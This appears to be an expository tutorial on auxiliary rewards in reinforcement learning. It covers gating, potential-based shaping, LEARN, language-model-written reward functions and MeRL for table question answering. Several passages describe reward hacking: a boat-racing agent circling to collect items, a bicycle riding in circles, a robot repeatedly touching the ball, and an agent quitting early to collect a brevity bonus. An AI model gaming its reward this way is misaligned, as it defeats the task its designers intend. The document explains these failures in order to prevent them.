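# Auxiliary rewards computed from trajectory features, for tasks whose own reward is sparse or underspecified

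## Sparse rewards, underspecified rewards and what an auxiliary reward adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to take actions like those that earned high rewards. For many tasks, the only reward a designer can specify with confidence is 1 if the agent did the task and 0 if it did not. Designers often add an auxiliary reward, which is computed from the agent's behaviour along the way, such as how many steps it took or how well its actions match its instructions.

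A small maze shows why the verdict alone can fall short. Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, describe an agent that moves on a grid it cannot see. It receives the instruction "Right Up Up Right", makes a series of moves, and earns 1 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. These three series all earn 1:

- Right, Up, Up, Right
- Left, Right, Right, Up, Up, Right
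- Up, Right, Right, Up

Only "Right, Up, Up, Right" follows the instruction.

Some standard vocabulary attaches to this picture. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses its actions, and training consists of changing that rule. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The task reward is the reward for having done the task. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory,

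$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maze pays once, at the end, so with $\gamma = 1$ the return is simply the task reward. The same terms carry over to language models. In the mapping that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out, the policy is the model, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and one attempt is a complete response. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, and nearly everyone sets $\gamma$ to 1.

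### Two faults in one reward

A task reward is sparse when almost every trajectory of an untrained agent earns zero. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) instead describes a sparse reward as one that is zero in most states.

Sparse rewards become harder to learn from as the task gets longer. The maze's goal lies two squares right and two up from the start. There are 256 ways to make four moves, and on an open grid 6 of them end at the goal, so random movement succeeds about once in 43 attempts, which is often enough for an agent to learn. If the goal were four squares right and four up, eight random moves would end there about once in 940 attempts. At six right and six up, twelve random moves would succeed about once in 18,000. Until the first success, every attempt earns zero reward, so the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

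A task reward can also be underspecified, meaning that it gives the same value to trajectories the designer would rank differently. All six four-move routes to the goal earn 1, but only one follows the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues call a trajectory spurious when it succeeds by accident. Agarwal and Norouzi (2019) explain in a blog post that an agent may solve one maze with spurious moves and then fail when given an unseen instruction.

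A sparse reward makes any success hard to find, whereas an underspecified reward leaves the agent to choose among successes that the reward doesn't distinguish. Better search helps with sparsity but does little for underspecification, and can make it worse because a wider search also finds more accidental successes. Agarwal and colleagues separated the two problems in their maze experiment by giving the agent correct trajectories mixed with spurious ones, so it didn't have to search. It did worse on new mazes than an agent that had seen only correct trajectories.

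### Features, and rewards built from them

A trajectory feature is a number computed from a trajectory $\tau$ and, where there is one, the instruction or question $x$. With features $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the usual auxiliary reward is a weighted sum:

$$F(\tau, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, f_i(\tau, x).$$

The weights can come from the designer or from a learning procedure. Agarwal and colleagues explain why the policy cannot work out such preferences by itself. It emits one action at a time, so it has only limited access to properties of the whole sequence, and the preference it forms among successful trajectories may be needlessly complicated. A feature computed after the attempt can use the complete sequence.

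The maze features compare counts. One feature equals 1 if "Right" occurs in the instruction as often as the move right occurs in the trajectory, and 0 otherwise. There is such a feature for every combination of a word and a move, 16 in all, and 256 more compare the counts of pairs. The trajectory "Left, Right, Right, Up, Up, Right" contains three moves right where the instruction has two, so the single-count features distinguish it from the correct route. "Up, Right, Right, Up" has two moves right and two up, as the instruction does, so the single-count features cannot distinguish it from the correct route. The pair features can if a pair means two consecutive moves, because the instruction contains "Up Up" and this trajectory does not.

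Auxiliary rewards are easy to confuse with auxiliary learning tasks, which do something else. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained a game-playing agent on side exercises, for example changing the pixels in one patch of the screen as much as possible. Each exercise $c$ had its own reward $R^{(c)}$ and its own policy $\pi_c$, and the whole system maximised

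$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\!\left[R^{(c)}\right].$$

The subscripts show which policy each reward applies to. The policy $\pi$ that plays the game is scored only on the game's reward. The side policies share layers of the neural network with it, so training them improves the network's internal representation of the screen, but they never choose a move in the game. If Jaderberg and colleagues had used pixel change as an auxiliary reward, the term would have been $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R + \lambda R^{(c)}]$, and the playing policy could have earned the added reward by spinning on the spot.

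Another of their auxiliary tasks was to predict the next reward from recent frames. They trained the predictor on a skewed sample in which half the examples contained a reward, which was safe because the predictor was used only to shape the network's features. With these additions the agent averaged 87% of expert human performance on a set of three-dimensional mazes, against 54% without them. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly describes the parts of a network devoted to such tasks as operating only in training and not affecting how the agent acts afterwards. Auxiliary tasks can therefore speed up learning from a sparse reward, but they do not change the policy's objective, so they do not fix an underspecified reward.

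### Adding and gating

An auxiliary reward $F$ is part of the policy's objective, so the designer has to decide how to combine it with the task reward $R$. The simplest rule is to add it with a weight $\lambda$, giving $R + \lambda F$. The main alternative is gating, which adds the auxiliary reward only on trajectories that also receive the task reward. When $R$ is 0 or 1, the gated reward is $R + \lambda R F$.

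Suppose the maze allows ten moves, the agent may stop at any time, and the designer rewards short trajectories with the feature $F = 1 - n/10$, where $n$ is the number of moves. In a careful success, the agent follows the instruction in four moves, so $F = 0.6$. In a sloppy success, it starts with a pointless step left and back and needs six moves, so $F = 0.4$. In a failure, it gives up after one move, so $F = 0.9$.

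| Attempt | $R$ | $F$ | Added, $\lambda = 1$ | Added, $\lambda = 2.5$ | Added, $\lambda = 4$ | Gated, $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful success | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Sloppy success | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 0 |

Under addition the failure overtakes a success once $\lambda$ exceeds 1 divided by the difference in their features. It passes the sloppy success at $\lambda = 1/(0.9 - 0.4) = 2$ and the careful one at $\lambda = 1/(0.9 - 0.6) \approx 3.3$. That might suggest that any weight below 2 is safe. It is not, because an agent early in training cannot simply pick the careful success. Say that an honest attempt ends in the careful success with probability $p$ and otherwise wanders until the ten moves run out, where $F = 0$. The honest attempt is then worth $p(1 + 0.6\lambda)$ on average, and giving up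 is worth $0.9\lambda$ every time. Giving up wins when

$$\lambda > \frac{p}{0.9 - 0.6\,p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this weight is the 3.3 found above, and at $p = 0.05$ it is about 0.06. The rarer success is, the smaller the weight at which the feature outweighs the task reward. Adding an auxiliary reward is therefore most dangerous on sparse tasks, where designers are most tempted to add one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that simply adding an auxiliary reward to the task reward can produce policies that depart from the behaviour the task reward specifies. They instead learn how to mix the two. An inner loop trains a policy on an adjustable mixture of the rewards, and an outer loop scores that policy on the task reward alone and adjusts the mixture accordingly. If the auxiliary reward is misleading, its coefficient can fall to zero.

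With gating, giving up earns 0 at every $\lambda$, so an honest attempt is better however small $p$ is. But gating doesn't help with sparsity, because an agent that has never succeeded has never received the auxiliary reward. If penalties push $\lambda F$ below $-1$, a success scores worse than a failure. Agarwal and colleagues use a gate without the separate task term, $R \cdot F$, so a success's reward depends only on the features.

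Among successful trajectories, the feature still determines which gets more reward. In this example, the careful route happens to be shorter, so the feature favours it. If the instruction had described a six-move detour, an agent that followed it would get $F = 0.4$, while one that cut the corner in four moves would get 0.6. Both would pass the gate, so the agent that ignored the instruction would receive more reward.

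For language models, where the task reward $R$ is often a grade between 0 and 1, *What Broke & Why* (2026) states the rule as $R + g(R) \cdot (\text{sum of auxiliaries})$, with a gate $g$ that increases as the answer improves. For an agent that answers questions by searching, the gate is $F_1 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(F_1)$, where $F_1$ is the answer's score. The gate is 0 for a wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half-right one and about 0.73 for a perfect one. The paper argues that with such a gate, improving the auxiliaries "can't come at the expense of correctness".

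Gated auxiliary rewards can still hurt performance on a task. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, trained language models on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with gated rewards for keeping answers short. When they dropped the gated rewards (on writing these included a second quality score), one model's mathematics score rose by 7.9 points and its writing score fell by 5.3. This is partly because of how such training turns rewards into updates. Methods of the GRPO family sample several answers to one prompt and score each against the group's mean and standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the task reward no longer separates them and only length determines their ranking. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes a tiny difference in length score count as much as a large one. In Leng and colleagues' example, one correct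 answer whose length score is 0.01 below the other seven receives −2.47. That is a larger penalty than the −1.87 a wrong answer receives in a group with four wrong answers and four correct ones that all have full length scores.

The repair gives the same auxiliary score to every answer that earns the full task reward, and it prevents the auxiliary reward from reversing the task reward's ranking of the other answers. On the same model, it kept most of the gain in mathematics and also beat the ordinary gated version on writing. The evidence comes from only one mixture of tasks, but it covers three models. On all three, neither keeping nor dropping the gated rewards was best on every task.

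### Constraining, scheduling and re-ranking

Another option is to maximize the feature under the constraint that task return does not fall. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, applied this to an auxiliary reward for visiting unfamiliar states in Atari games. At a fixed weight, that reward helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are sparse, and hurt in *James Bond*. They wanted the policy trained on both rewards to earn as many points as the best policy trained on points alone. That best score isn't known in advance, so they trained a second policy on points alone for comparison. A multiplier raises the weight on points when the mixed policy falls behind and drops back otherwise. In both games, their method matched the better of two alternatives, training on points alone and adding the auxiliary reward at a fixed weight.

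The constraint holds on average over all of the policy's trajectories, whereas the gate applies to each one. An agent that cannot solve some mazes could therefore quit those immediately, collect 0.9 for brevity each time, and still satisfy the constraint. With a length reward, quitting those mazes early may even be desirable.

Scheduling changes the weight of the auxiliary reward over time. Training on the feature before the task can address sparsity by bringing the policy close enough to success that it starts to receive the task reward. The feature can also be used during task training, as in the rules above. Using it afterward can address underspecification by selecting among the successes the policy has already found, though a late phase on the feature alone could undo the task training unless a gate or constraint protects it. Chen and colleagues doubt that one constant weight suits a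 whole run, since an agent may benefit from exploring early and later exploiting the rewards it has found.

Re-ranking does not change the policy. The trained agent produces several finished outputs, the feature scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This takes little compute, and the policy cannot learn to exploit a feature it never trains on. But on a new problem, the system has no task reward with which to gate the feature. A re-ranker that used only brevity would return the failed attempt from the three maze attempts.

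Agarwal and colleagues compared re-ranking with auxiliary-reward training on questions about tables, where the agent writes a small program to find the answer. Re-ranking with their features alone lowered test accuracy by 3.0 points. Adding the policy's own probability for each output turned that loss into a gain of 0.2 points, and training with the gated auxiliary reward gave a gain of 0.8. They point out that a gated reward only has to distinguish good successes from accidental ones, while a re-ranker must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

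### Proxies and reward hacking

The maze's designer rewarded brevity as a stand-in for following the instruction without wasted moves, which is harder to measure. A measurable stand-in of this kind is called a proxy. Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward without doing what the designer wants, or while undoing it. An agent that quits the maze after one move is hacking the brevity reward. Yang and colleagues give the standard example of a boat-racing game that rewarded an agent for picking up items as well as for winning. The agent circled a small area, collecting the same items over and over, and never finished the race.

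The task reward in the maze is also a proxy. It is meant to reward understanding the instruction, but an agent that reaches the goal by accident collects it as well, which is why Agarwal and Norouzi treat underspecified rewards as a route to reward hacking. An auxiliary reward is meant to correct this proxy but is itself a proxy. Yang and colleagues observe that every added term gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. By that reasoning, the 272 features in Agarwal and colleagues' auxiliary reward for the maze give an agent many ways to exploit it, but the gate limits exploitation to trajectories that reach the goal.

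## The bicycle that rode in circles, and rewards built from potentials

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. A rider that steers at random almost never arrives, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away from it. They report, in a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent received the added reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so every lap gave a net gain in reward.

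Researchers call the practice of adding rewards to guide learning "reward shaping". Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a similar failure with a soccer-playing robot. Its designers wanted it to score goals and also rewarded it for touching the ball, so it learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible.

In both cases the agent could collect an auxiliary reward repeatedly for the same progress. Making that reward smaller helps only up to a point, since enough repetitions can still add up to more than the task reward. Ng and colleagues propose subtracting the auxiliary reward whenever the agent undoes the progress.

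### Paying for changes in a potential

The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the added reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Take an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

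$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots + \big[\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big].$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every other state between the first and the last. They all cancel, which leaves

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

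If the potential of the final state is zero, the agent's return changes from $G$ to $G - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot choose where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change.

A small version of the bicycle problem shows the difference. Four places A, B, C and D form a one-way ring, and from C the rider can also turn off to the goal, which gives a task reward of 1. The distances to the goal are 3 from A, 2 from B, 1 from C and 2 from D. A naive designer gives a reward of 0.4 for each step that brings the rider closer. A second designer uses the potentials $\Phi(A) = 0$, $\Phi(B) = \Phi(D) = 0.4$, $\Phi(C) = 0.8$ and $\Phi(\text{goal}) = 0$. Let $\gamma = 0.9$.

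| Step | Progress bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0 = 0.36 |
| B to C | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.32 |
| C to D | 0 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.44 |
| D to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = −0.40 |
| C to goal | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 |

With the progress bonus, a rider who starts at A and goes straight to the goal collects bonuses worth 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 = 1.08 after discounting. The task reward on the third step adds 0.81, for a total of 1.89. The first lap of the ring earns 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.76, and each later lap is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ times the one before. Circling forever therefore earns 0.76 / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 2.21, which is more than going to the goal earns, so the rider never leaves the ring.

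With the potential, a lap earns 0.36 + 0.288 − 0.356 − 0.292 = 0. The direct ride's added rewards also sum to 0, so it still earns its task reward of 0.81.

Without the factor $\gamma$ in the formula, a step away from the goal would lose 0.4, as much as a step closer earns. A lap would then earn 0.4 + 0.36 − 0.324 − 0.292 = 0.144, because the gains come first and discounting shrinks the later losses more.

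Conversely, Ng and colleagues prove that, apart from rescaling the original reward, any change without the potential form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still be able to use such a change safely. The paper also gives ways to build potentials from distances and from subgoals.

### What the guarantee requires

The potential has to be zero wherever an episode can end. Müller and Kudenko (2026) state this requirement for tasks with finite episodes in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. If the second designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but not where the rider falls, a rider who reaches C and falls off there on the next step ends in a state with potential 0.8 and keeps $0.9^3 \times 0.8 \approx 0.58$, with no task reward. If all the potentials were 50% larger, falling off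 would earn 0.87, more than the 0.81 for arriving.

In tasks that never end, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) rely on this argument in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, but they check it on a three-state task that ends after two steps forward. The best policy there is worth 0.9. Setting the potential to 1 everywhere changes that value to 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, where the leftover term is still 0.81. All four potentials they tried left the best policy unchanged, but a potential of −10 at the end state would have made staying put forever better than moving forward. Ignoring the start term, which is the same for both, moving forward would be worth 0.9 − 8.1 = −7.2 and staying put would be worth −1.

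A potential may change during training. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that the guarantee survives this. The cancellation works as long as the amount the agent gains on entering a state equals the amount it loses on leaving, so the reward has to be

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t),$$

with each potential taken at the time of the visit. This is easy to get wrong. In the design of Hounwanou and colleagues, a language model splits a task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress on the current one, and the rating serves as the potential. Their algorithm uses the old subgoal for both potentials in a step, even if the agent has just completed it. Say the rating is 1 on completing "pick up the key" and 0.1 for the next subgoal in the same state. The agent gains on the basis of 1, loses on the basis of 0.1, and keeps the difference of 0.9 before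 discounting. Each change of subgoal can therefore leave a payment that never cancels. Rating the new state under the new subgoal would fix this.

A potential that depends on the policy causes a different problem. If the potential is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, the total is still $G - \Phi(s_0)$, but the agent can now raise it by giving a low estimate at the start. Holding the potential fixed during each policy update removes that incentive. Writing a reward as a difference therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe, and some difference-form rewards have failed in language-model agents.

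### Faster learning, same ties

The cancellation that makes potentials safe also limits what they can do. In the maze with the instruction "Right Up Up Right", the routes "Right, Up, Up, Right" and "Up, Right, Right, Up" both earn 1. Because they start in the same place, a potential adds the same total to both, and they remain tied. This holds even if the potential depends on how well the agent's past moves fit the instruction. Potentials can therefore speed up learning from a sparse reward, but when the reward is underspecified, they cannot make the right successes score higher than the others.

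Potential-based rewards have no effect in training methods that score only whole trajectories, such as GRPO. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, they add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the total reward of every answer to a prompt. The group's average shifts by the same amount, so the update doesn't change. These rewards can help only when the training method assigns credit to individual steps.

A potential can still influence which success the agent finds first. Some learners keep Q-values, which are estimates of the return that follows from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving such a learner potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting its Q-values at the potential. The potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good. In the maze, a guess that favours the instructed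 moves might lead the agent to find the instructed route first, and the agent may then stick with it. But if it finds "Up, Right, Right, Up" first, the potential gives it no lasting reason to switch.

A designer who wants to break ties could leave the final potential in place. The added reward then totals $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. This is an ordinary auxiliary reward for the trajectory's final state, and it needs a gate or a carefully chosen weight like any other.

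### LEARN: a potential from matching actions to an instruction

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney built a potential from a trajectory feature. Their system, LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network), rates how well an agent's actions in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* fit an instruction such as "go to the left and then go down the ladder".

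The feature is an action-frequency vector. The game has 18 possible actions, and the vector lists the fraction of the agent's steps so far that went to each. An agent that has moved left six times, moved down twice and stood still twice has the entries 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with zeros elsewhere. A neural network takes this vector $f_t$ and the instruction and gives a probability $p_R$ that they are related and a probability $p_U$ that they are unrelated. The potential and the added reward are

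$$\phi(f_t) = p_R(f_t) - p_U(f_t), \qquad R_{\text{lang}} = \gamma\,\phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t-1}),$$

and the agent trains on the task reward plus $\lambda R_{\text{lang}}$. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$ and a move to the left raises the potential from 0.4 to 0.5, $R_{\text{lang}}$ is 0.495 − 0.4 = 0.095. If the agent moves right instead and the potential falls to 0.3, $R_{\text{lang}}$ is −0.103.

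To train the network, Goyal and colleagues cut recordings of 20 human games into 2,708 three-second clips. They paid online workers to write instructions for the clips and kept 6,870 of the instructions. Each matching pair combined an instruction with the action frequencies from part of its clip. For mismatched pairs, they swapped in another clip's instruction or replaced the frequencies with a random vector. The actions were identified only by numbers from 0 to 17, so the network had to learn from the pairs which number meant "left".

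A potential is supposed to depend on the current state, but action frequencies depend on earlier actions. Goyal and colleagues therefore treat the running count of actions as part of the state, so that the theorem of Ng and colleagues applies. However, the formula Goyal and colleagues give treats the last step of an episode like any other. Implemented as written, it leaves the agent with $\lambda\gamma^T\phi(f_T)$, a reward for finishing with a mix of actions that fits the instruction.

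They tested LEARN on 15 tasks, each with a reward of 1 for getting from a fixed start to a fixed goal and 0 otherwise. The agents trained for 500,000 steps, with ten runs per task on the task reward alone and thirty with language (ten for each of three descriptions). They chose $\lambda$ for each task using only the other 14 tasks.

Agents with the language reward successfully completed 1,529 episodes on average, against 903 without it, which is a 69% increase, although the paper gives 60%. The agents with the language reward reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps. They learned significantly faster on 11 tasks and slower on one, with no significant change on three. After training, their policies succeeded significantly more often on eight tasks, with no significant difference on the other seven. A reward built from a true potential does not change which policy is best, so the agents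 without the language reward had probably not finished learning.

The gain disappeared where the feature matched the instruction poorly. The task that got worse had descriptions such as "Jump once then down". Players usually jump while moving left or right, and people describe all of these moves as jumping, so the network did not learn clearly which actions "jump" referred to. On another task, two descriptions mentioned going down a ladder and sped up learning significantly. With a third description that didn't mention the ladder, the language reward discouraged moving down, and the gain was no longer significant.

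Goyal and colleagues counted how often the agent reached the goal but did not check whether it followed the instruction on the way, so their results are evidence only about sparse rewards. The feature would also be a weak measure of whether the agent followed the instruction, because action frequencies leave out order, like the single-count features in the maze.

Cao, Ramachandra and Yu (2023), in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise LEARN on these grounds and add that it receives no information about objects, so it cannot detect whether a jump cleared the skull. Their version compares the instruction with 15 frames of video from each clip. On the same 15 tasks, it averaged about 1,760 successful episodes, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN. This gain was much smaller than the one LEARN had achieved with action counts over training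 without language.

### Potentials and bonuses from language models

LEARN needed thousands of human-written instructions for one game. Müller and Kudenko replaced the human labels with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It receives two pictures of a simulated robot arm and a short description of the goal, and picks the picture that shows more progress. A second network learns a score $r_\psi$ from many such choices, and the potential is

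$$\Phi(s) = 0.9 \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(r_\psi(s)),$$

or 0 if the episode ends in $s$. The sigmoid squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, so that an agent that reaches the goal still sees a positive reward after the potential is gone. Whenever the potential changes, they recompute the added rewards in the agent's stored experience.

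They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, and added the task reward to it for a fair comparison. On opening a window and opening a microwave, the two methods helped about equally. On pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch, the direct reward interfered with learning, and some agents settled on policies that were worse at the task. The potential improved on the task reward alone on all five tasks, with five training runs per method.

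The labels behind these results were often wrong. The model used for the simpler tasks chose the right picture 59% of the time for the button and 55% for the window, where always picking the same picture would score 49.5%. It chose the second picture at least 80% of the time. On two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, its choices were no better than chance, but the potential still gave a slight improvement.

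Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a labeller whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on the door task. More accurate labels led to faster learning. When every label was wrong, the agents tended to start more slowly than those with no added reward, but they still learned the task and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may make an agent explore more. If so, part of the benefit in their other experiments may have come from extra exploration rather than from information supplied by the vision-language model. Similarly, LEARN still helped on one task after Goyal and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the potential.

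Hounwanou and colleagues have no comparable evidence for their language-model potential. They switched it off in their only training experiment because rating every step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

Language models can also write reward functions as code, usually without the potential form. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write bonuses for small grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of its functions gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as a task reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles, as the bicycle had 28 years earlier, and succeeded about 5% of the time.

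Milestone bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, are safer if the agent can collect each one only once per episode. Wang and colleagues point out that even one-time bonuses can change which trajectory is best, because an agent that picks up the key and then fails keeps the 0.2. A designer could turn the bonus into a potential by setting $\Phi = 0.2$ while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. The agent would then lose the 0.2 when it drops the key or the episode ends.

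The bonuses had very uneven effects. These are success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. "Revised" means the model could rewrite its function up to three times after short trial runs.

| Task | No bonus | Model-written, first attempt | Model-written, revised | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
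| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The first attempts on DoorKey had a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so some functions nearly solved the task and others did not help. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where agents already succeeded fairly often without a bonus, every kind of bonus lowered the average. Wang and colleagues did not test potential-based rewards in this comparison, so it does not show how much of the harm the guarantee would have prevented.

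During revision, the language model received a list of common mistakes and automatic warnings. For instance, if the agent's average reward was above 0.5 but it succeeded less than 20% of the time, the model received a warning that the agent might be collecting bonuses without doing the task. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numbers and asked for a better function, success on KeyCorridor was 11.5%. With the list but no specific warnings, it was 70.7%, which suggests that most of the gain came from general advice about reward design. They then gave that advice for the first attempt as well and tested three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences between first attempts and revisions remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

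The warning about high reward and low success can also go off when nothing is wrong. In a smaller test with three runs per setting, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. An agent that uses its bonuses well but has not yet learned to finish the task also has high reward and low success, and a short trial run may not be enough to distinguish it from one walking in circles.

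## Programs that reach the right answer for the wrong reason

Potential-based shaping does not separate successes that earn the same reward, so an agent with an underspecified reward needs an auxiliary reward that ranks its successes. On a realistic task, a designer may think of a dozen plausible features for this reward but have no obvious way to weight them. Agarwal and colleagues developed Meta Reward Learning (MeRL), which learns the weights from data.

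The method is mainly for answering questions about tables. The agent reads a question and writes a short program, similar to a database query. It earns 1 if the program's output matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The training data contain questions, tables and answers, but no programs. One example uses a medal table with the columns Rank, Nation, Gold and Silver. The USA is ranked first, with 10 gold medals and 12 silver. Of the other six nations, Great Britain has the most gold medals (9) and China has the most silver (11).

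The question is "Which nation won the most silver medal?" and the answer is the USA. Three programs return it:

- Find the row with the highest number under Silver and return its nation.
- Find the row with the highest number under Gold and return its nation.
- Find the row with the lowest number under Rank and return its nation.

All three earn 1. If China had won 13 silver medals instead of 11, only the first program would still give the right answer.

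Agents write such programs for real questions too. Agarwal and colleagues compared MeRL with MAPO (Memory Augmented Policy Optimization), the best earlier method, which trains on the task reward alone. Asked for the densest tree in India, the MAPO agent wrote a program that looked up the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India. For "Who was the first oldest living president?", its program returned the first row, which was right only because the table was in date order. For a question about languages with at least 20,000 speakers, it counted the languages with more than 20,000. The MeRL agent wrote the correct program in all three cases.

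### Collecting several successes for each question

MeRL ranks successful programs against each other, so it needs more than one per question. It keeps those it has found in a buffer. The usual training objective is poor at filling this buffer. Let $\mathcal{A}^+$ be the set of successful programs for a question $x$, and let $\pi(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the policy writes program $a$. The expected reward is

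$$\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^+} \pi(a \mid x),$$

which is the chance of writing any successful program at all. It is the same whether the policy varies between several successes or always writes one of them. For the search phase, Agarwal and colleagues instead maximised the average log-probability of the successful programs,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^+|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}^+} \log \pi(a \mid x).$$

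The logarithm falls steeply towards zero, so this objective heavily penalises a policy that neglects any one of them.

Leaving out the rank program, suppose the policy writes the gold program 30% of the time and the silver program 1% of the time, and every other program fails. Suppose also that the policy has a separate score for each program and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A small step on the expected reward raises the gold program's score in proportion to 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21, and the silver program's in proportion to 0.01 × 0.69 ≈ 0.007. The gold program gains 30 times as much, though it was ahead only by chance. A step on the average log-probability of the two programs raises their scores in proportion to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.49, so the silver program catches up, and training settles when each has a probability of one half.

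In their blog post, Agarwal and Norouzi explain the difference using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an asymmetric measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Minimising it in one direction produces a policy that covers all the peaks of the target distribution ("mode covering"), while minimising it in the other produces one that may settle on a single peak ("mode seeking").

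Agarwal and colleagues' method, MAPOX, fills its buffer with programs from random search, mode-covering training and MAPO, then trains a policy on expected reward starting from that buffer. On both datasets, the mode-covering search reduced the share of questions without any successful program by a few percentage points, and it generally found many more successes per question. But it collects programs that succeed by accident as readily as those that succeed for the right reason, so a fuller buffer also contains more programs that the agent should not learn from.

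### Eleven features and a gate

The features measure how much of the question a program uses and how long the program is. Software first marks the entities in the question, which are its numbers, its dates and any phrases that also appear in the table. It then weights each column by how well it matches the question.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Share of the question's entities that the program uses, with longer entities counting more |
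| 2, 3, 4 | The same share for dates, text strings and numbers separately |
| 5 | Share of the entities, all counting equally |
| 6 | Share of the longest entities |
| 7 | Share of the matching columns that the program uses, with better matches counting more |
| 8 | Share of the matching columns, all counting equally |
| 9 | Share of the best-matching columns |
| 10 | Number of expressions in the program, as a fraction |
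| 11 | Weighted entity and column matches, divided by the number of expressions |

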